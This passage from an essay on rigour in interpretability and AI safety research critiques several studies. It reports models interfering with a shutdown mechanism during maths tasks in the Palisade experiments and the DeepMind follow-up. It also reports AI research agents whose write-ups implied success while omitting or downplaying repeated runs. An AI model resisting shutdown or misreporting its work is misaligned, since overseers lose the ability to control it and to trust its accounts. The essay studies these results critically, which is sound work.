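A comparison with random networks can't show that an explanation misdescribes something a network has learned. *A Toy Model of Universality*, the paper for which Nanda had predicted the algorithm in advance, is an example. Its main network learned to take two of the 120 possible reorderings of five items and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

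Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. According to the prediction, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

tr(*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹)).

Here *ρ*(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The correct answer gets the highest score. Sam Marks contributed the core idea, and Nanda developed the complete version. The theory was attractive, partly because the angle-adding algorithm from the grokking paper is a special case of it.

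Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported four kinds of evidence:

- Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores.
- The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of patterns from those two sets.
- The researchers could extract the product matrices from the neurons with almost no error.
- Removing the larger matrix product from the neurons raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing what the theory treated as noise did no harm.

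They then studied two network designs on seven mathematical groups, with four random starting points each, and concluded that all the networks implemented the algorithm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for reorderings of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets. The simplest neurons check whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Such a neuron might add 1 for an even first input and subtract 1 for an odd one, and do the opposite for the second input. The total is zero exactly when both inputs are even or both are odd, in which case the combined reordering is even. Other neurons use similar cancellations to test whether the combined reordering puts a particular item in a particular position. Twenty-five such tests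 are enough to identify any reordering of five items.

Much of the earlier evidence fits this explanation equally well. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the classes two reorderings share produces scores that correlate with the predicted matrix scores. Both explanations also imply that removing the important components will ruin performance. But apart from the even-or-odd case, where each matrix is a single number, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network looks up matrices or multiplies them.

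Stander and colleagues tested their own explanation by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy from 99.99% to 0%, while reversing both left it perfect. Matrix multiplication would produce the same pattern, since two minus signs cancel, so this test doesn't distinguish their explanation from the matrix theory. Another test distinguishes them better. The researchers changed the neurons to make negative totals positive instead of zero. A neuron that checks for exact cancellation should then work better, because it responds to every total except zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they say the matrix theory doesn't predict.

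Stander and colleagues' explanation accounts for more of the evidence, but they tested it on only two of the original seven groups. It can't apply unchanged to addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and the numbers don't divide into exact classes of this kind. The original measurements, including the correlations and the effects of removing components, remain useful. But the inference that the network multiplies matrices failed, and so did the claim about all the networks, which depended on it.

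### How often authors state their assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. In a patching study, for example, an author might assume that the patch doesn't activate a path the model doesn't normally use.

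Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them elsewhere. More importantly, eight papers treated a validation score, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the network's output, as support for a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would identify the mechanism. Five did this fully and three partly. The other two papers were studies of how these scores fail. One of them was by Makelov and colleagues, and Lin and Liu list Geiger, who co-wrote the critical reply, as a co-author of its conference version. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and had one person code them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is across the field.

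Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and report that 0 of 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions "under any rule or coder". But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and metadata, and such a section would be in the body of a paper. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the coders found no sign of such a section in the 30 abstracts. Lin and Liu disclose their coding method, and they hedge their count of papers that substitute a validation score, which ranges from 19 to 26 depending on how they resolve disagreements. But they still call the absence of dedicated sections a robust finding.

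## Hype in safety papers and the statement of limitations

Nanda thinks researchers should be more doubtful of a result when it excites them. He reasons that most true findings are dull while a fair number of false ones are exciting, so excitement is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. In AI safety, exciting results are often frightening, and journalists and legislators may repeat them without the caveats.

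### The arithmetic of exciting results

Suppose a laboratory's experiments confirm 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. The laboratory tests 1,000 exciting hypotheses, of which 10% are true. It confirms 80 of the 100 true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, so only 80 of its 170 positive results (47%) are right. It then tests 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, of which half are true. It confirms 400 true ones and 50 false ones, so 89% of its positive results are right, although the experiments are no better.

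A further test can make up the difference. If the laboratory retests its 170 exciting positives with an equally good experiment whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, 64 true hypotheses and 9 false ones will pass, so 88% of the remaining positives will be right.

The argument assumes that exciting hypotheses are less likely to be true. Some are exciting because they are important rather than surprising, and these may be as likely to be true as ordinary hypotheses. Researchers may still check them less strictly. If that let 20% of false hypotheses pass instead of 10%, the 89% would fall to 80%. Nobody knows the real values for machine learning, and they can't be derived from Nanda's personal guess that at least half of papers are "basically useless".

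### Apparent self-preservation

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Many readers took the interference as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

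Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions. The user had asked the model to do the maths and to allow the shutdown, and the instructions may not have made clear which mattered more.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
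| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus a threat to wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. The researchers counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even a brief look around, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

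The final condition is the most informative because a model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the maths as before it. Compliance with the clearer instructions is weaker evidence, since a model with a weak drive to survive and a stronger tendency to obey would also comply. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

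Google DeepMind stated most of these limits itself. The team didn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and it didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. It concluded that this environment had too many confounders to provide compelling evidence of such a preference.

A Palisade researcher replied that the organization had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that much of the behavior came from something like a drive to complete tasks. Readers had therefore added the failed hypothesis to Palisade's result. The researcher did dispute how widely the remedy worked, because the instruction to put shutdown first hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tried.

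Public accounts didn't always distinguish between a model trying to finish a task and one trying to survive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal for 2026, quotes Representative Scott Perry, who told a House hearing that AI had sometimes chosen to further "its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. But in this experiment, the goal was to solve a set of maths problems that the user had assigned. Palisade concedes in the same appeal that current behavioral research mostly produces existence proofs, which reveal less than it would like about when and why models act as they do.

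The word "ambiguity" is also open to dispute. One commenter on the post objected that a warning to allow the shutdown isn't very ambiguous. One of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may suspect a trick. Gemini's written reasoning offers some support for this comparison, because in 89% of the non-compliant runs that followed a warning, it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

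Another commenter argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so capable models will keep finding reasons to avoid shutdown. On this view, a sentence in the prompt suppresses only one instance of the problem. The reply was that developers can control a goal supplied in the instructions much more easily than one a model carries from one context to another. These experiments can't settle that disagreement, which is mostly about future systems. They show that some models resisted shutdown during a task, and they provide no evidence of resistance after the task was over.

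### The unlearning method RMU

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method for making a model fail them. In its announcement of the work, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety claimed that unlearning removes such knowledge "from the model altogether".

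Nanda cites the method to warn beginners about missing ablations. He says the original paper credited the method's success to a meaningful steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behavior in an intended way when added to its activations, but that follow-up work found the vector worked because it was large enough to break the model, and a random vector worked just as well.

The paper's versions complicate this story. At launch the method was called CUT and the benchmark had 4,157 questions. By the version of 24 April 2024, Li and colleagues had renamed the method RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, and the benchmark had 3,668 questions. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out the two quantities that RMU tries to keep small during training:

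- on text to forget, ‖*a*′ − *cu*‖²
- on text to retain, ‖*a*′ − *a*‖²

Here *a* stands for the original model's activations at a chosen layer, *a*′ for those of the model in training, and *c* for a large number. The researchers pick the direction *u*, which has length 1, at random before training starts, so it has nothing to do with viruses or hacking. The random vector is thus part of RMU itself, and Nanda's criticism applies to the method's earlier form, which its authors replaced within weeks.

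*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains why a meaningless target can work. If all the text to be forgotten produces the same activations at one layer, the later layers can't distinguish one hazardous question from another, so they process them all the same way.

The claim that RMU removes knowledge has held up less well. Li and colleagues called RMU robust because neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks recovered the knowledge. A co-author later acknowledged that they had examined only probes and one automated attack. He or she also pointed to evidence that a little further training on unrelated text could restore the model's scores. A model can't learn virology from unrelated text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The co-author was no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning.

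RMU lowers scores on the benchmark while mostly preserving general ability, and it withstood the attacks tested in the paper. It is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs the narrower description, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

### Claims about general intelligence and scheming

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) criticized a bigger leap, from finding meaningful patterns inside a model to claiming progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The researchers probed systems ranging from random projections, which mix their inputs using random numbers, to transformers. All of them contained information that predicted outside variables, yet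 nobody had treated the simpler ones as steps towards AGI. The researchers concluded that such patterns can't count as evidence for AGI, and warned that people readily see human qualities in them.

An interpretability researcher could answer that most probing papers make no claim about AGI, and that trained networks sometimes beat randomized ones, as in the tests that located places on a map. The critique doesn't dispute those findings. It refutes only the inference that a network is generally intelligent because a probe can read information from it. Its conclusion is a little too strong, because a pattern that is somewhat more likely in a generally intelligent system than in a simple one is still weak evidence of general intelligence, though a successful probe by itself is hardly even weak evidence.

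In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers on scheming risked doing the same.

Palisade's defense of its shutdown work in effect responds to the complaint about anecdotes. An early existence proof of a dangerous behavior may be valuable, but readers also need to know how hard the researchers searched for it. A striking transcript is stronger evidence if it came from the second prompt tried than from the ten-thousandth. A Palisade researcher accepted this and reported that the shutdown result had appeared on about the second attempt. Summerfield and colleagues judged the evidence available in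 2025, so their critique can't show that later models don't scheme.

### Overstated reports by AI systems

Researchers can now delegate the write-up too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human-invented one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

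Both models' reports implied success, but the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5's transcript described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its reruns at all. Both reports also explained their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

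Owen and Bye don't decide between deliberate cheating, confusion and incoherence. In their subtitle, they make the broad prediction that AI "will claim otherwise", based on a few models and one task. Little in the reports was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence might still have missed the problem.

### What a useful limitations statement contains

One sentence giving the number of runs would have exposed the reruns. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda argues that authors have to document limitations because they know far more about their work than readers do. A reader can see that a paper tested one model, but not that the authors discarded three prompts before finding one that worked.

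Many limitations sections contain sentences like "Future work should study more models." This is nearly always true and changes nothing. A useful statement identifies a specific weakness, the claim it threatens, and whatever the authors did about it. The researcher in the earlier invented example, who trained a probe on true and false statements about cities, might write:

"The probe may be detecting which place names usually occur together, not falsity. A classifier given only the words was correct on 61% of the statements, so word choice explains some of the result. We haven't tested the probe on statements about other subjects, and if it fails on them, it isn't a general detector of false statements."

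Another researcher can tell from the last sentence which experiment to run and what result would count against the claim. The statement of limitations also has to agree with the abstract. If a researcher claims in the abstract to have built a lie detector, most readers won't see the limitations admitted on page nine.

Nanda thinks this kind of candor wins respect from the people whose opinion matters most to a researcher. He assumes a bold claim is false and looks for holes. If he finds one the authors haven't checked, he usually moves on to another paper. If they have anticipated it and given good evidence that it isn't a flaw, he finds the paper exciting. He thinks competent researchers can see through exaggeration, so it mostly impresses people whose judgment matters less. He is describing his own reading habits, and he admits he doesn't know whether candor makes a paper easier or harder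 to publish.

### Negative results and careers

Nanda would rather read a well-analyzed negative result than a poorly supported positive one. He counts failed replications of popular papers, and negative results for ideas that had looked promising, as contributions to knowledge. Readers learn more from a negative result when they expected the idea to work. In the invented laboratory, a negative result lowers the probability of an ordinary hypothesis from 50% to 18%, but lowers that of an exciting long shot only from 10% to about 2%.

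Readers of a negative result have to believe that the experiment could have succeeded. Nanda points out that a method can fail because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky, so a negative paper needs evidence of competence, such as the same code detecting an effect known to exist. He says he has received only positive feedback on the negative results he has published, but a student without his reputation might have a different experience.

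Incentives often favor bolder claims. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents accompanying new models as advertising, since companies write them mainly to attract customers and investors. Safety organizations also compete for money and attention, and Palisade's appeal to donors lists the newspapers and broadcasters that covered its findings. These incentives don't make a result false, but they are a reason to look up the original experiment.

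Nanda blames academics' hype on reviewers' taste for shiny work, and cites the NeurIPS 2021 experiment as rigorous evidence of such biases. The experiment measured how consistently two committees judged the same papers, which doesn't show that reviewers favor shiny work. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that about a tenth of all submissions went to both committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. They estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the process.

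The experiment is evidence of inconsistent reviewing. If all reviewers shared a taste for showy work, the committees would agree more often. To detect such a taste, researchers would have to rate papers for both showiness and rigor and see which predicted acceptance, or submit modest and boastful versions of the same paper. Nanda may be right about reviewers' tastes, which he knows from long experience, but this experiment can't confirm it. It does show that luck plays a large part in acceptance whether or not a student exaggerates.

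### Nanda's narrower aims for the field

Nanda has also scaled back what he claims for interpretability as a whole. He used to be enthusiastic about reverse-engineering entire models, but now considers the dream of doing so completely "basically doomed". He thinks models contain some understandable high-level structure that drives important behavior, along with a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Someone who wants to detect a dangerous request can largely ignore the tail, but it matters to anyone who wants a guarantee or claims to have understood most of a model.

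He applies the same restraint to his own work. He studied tiny networks trained on arithmetic for the grokking paper, but he no longer recommends this because he thinks the field has already learned the main lesson, that such networks are sometimes interpretable. He and others had hoped to learn much more from them than this existence proof. He also says that sparse autoencoders were not the breakthrough he had hoped for, though he still finds them useful for exploring behavior when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

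Nanda now aims for understanding that is partial but reliable enough to use, and he wants researchers to test it on practical tasks against strong baselines. Probes, one of the simplest techniques, have become a competitive way to monitor models for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, and they take little compute. The evidence for more elaborate methods is mixed. In one contest that Nanda admires, teams tried to discover the hidden goal of a specially trained model. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals came second, a result he calls a bit ambiguous.

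Nanda advises others to choose modest words, but "doomed" is a strong one. No experiment has shown that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and Cammarata argues that people can already understand most neurons, which counts against the forecast. However, Nanda presents the forecast as his own reading of the research so far, and he tells newcomers who believe in a direction he has criticized that he may be wrong.
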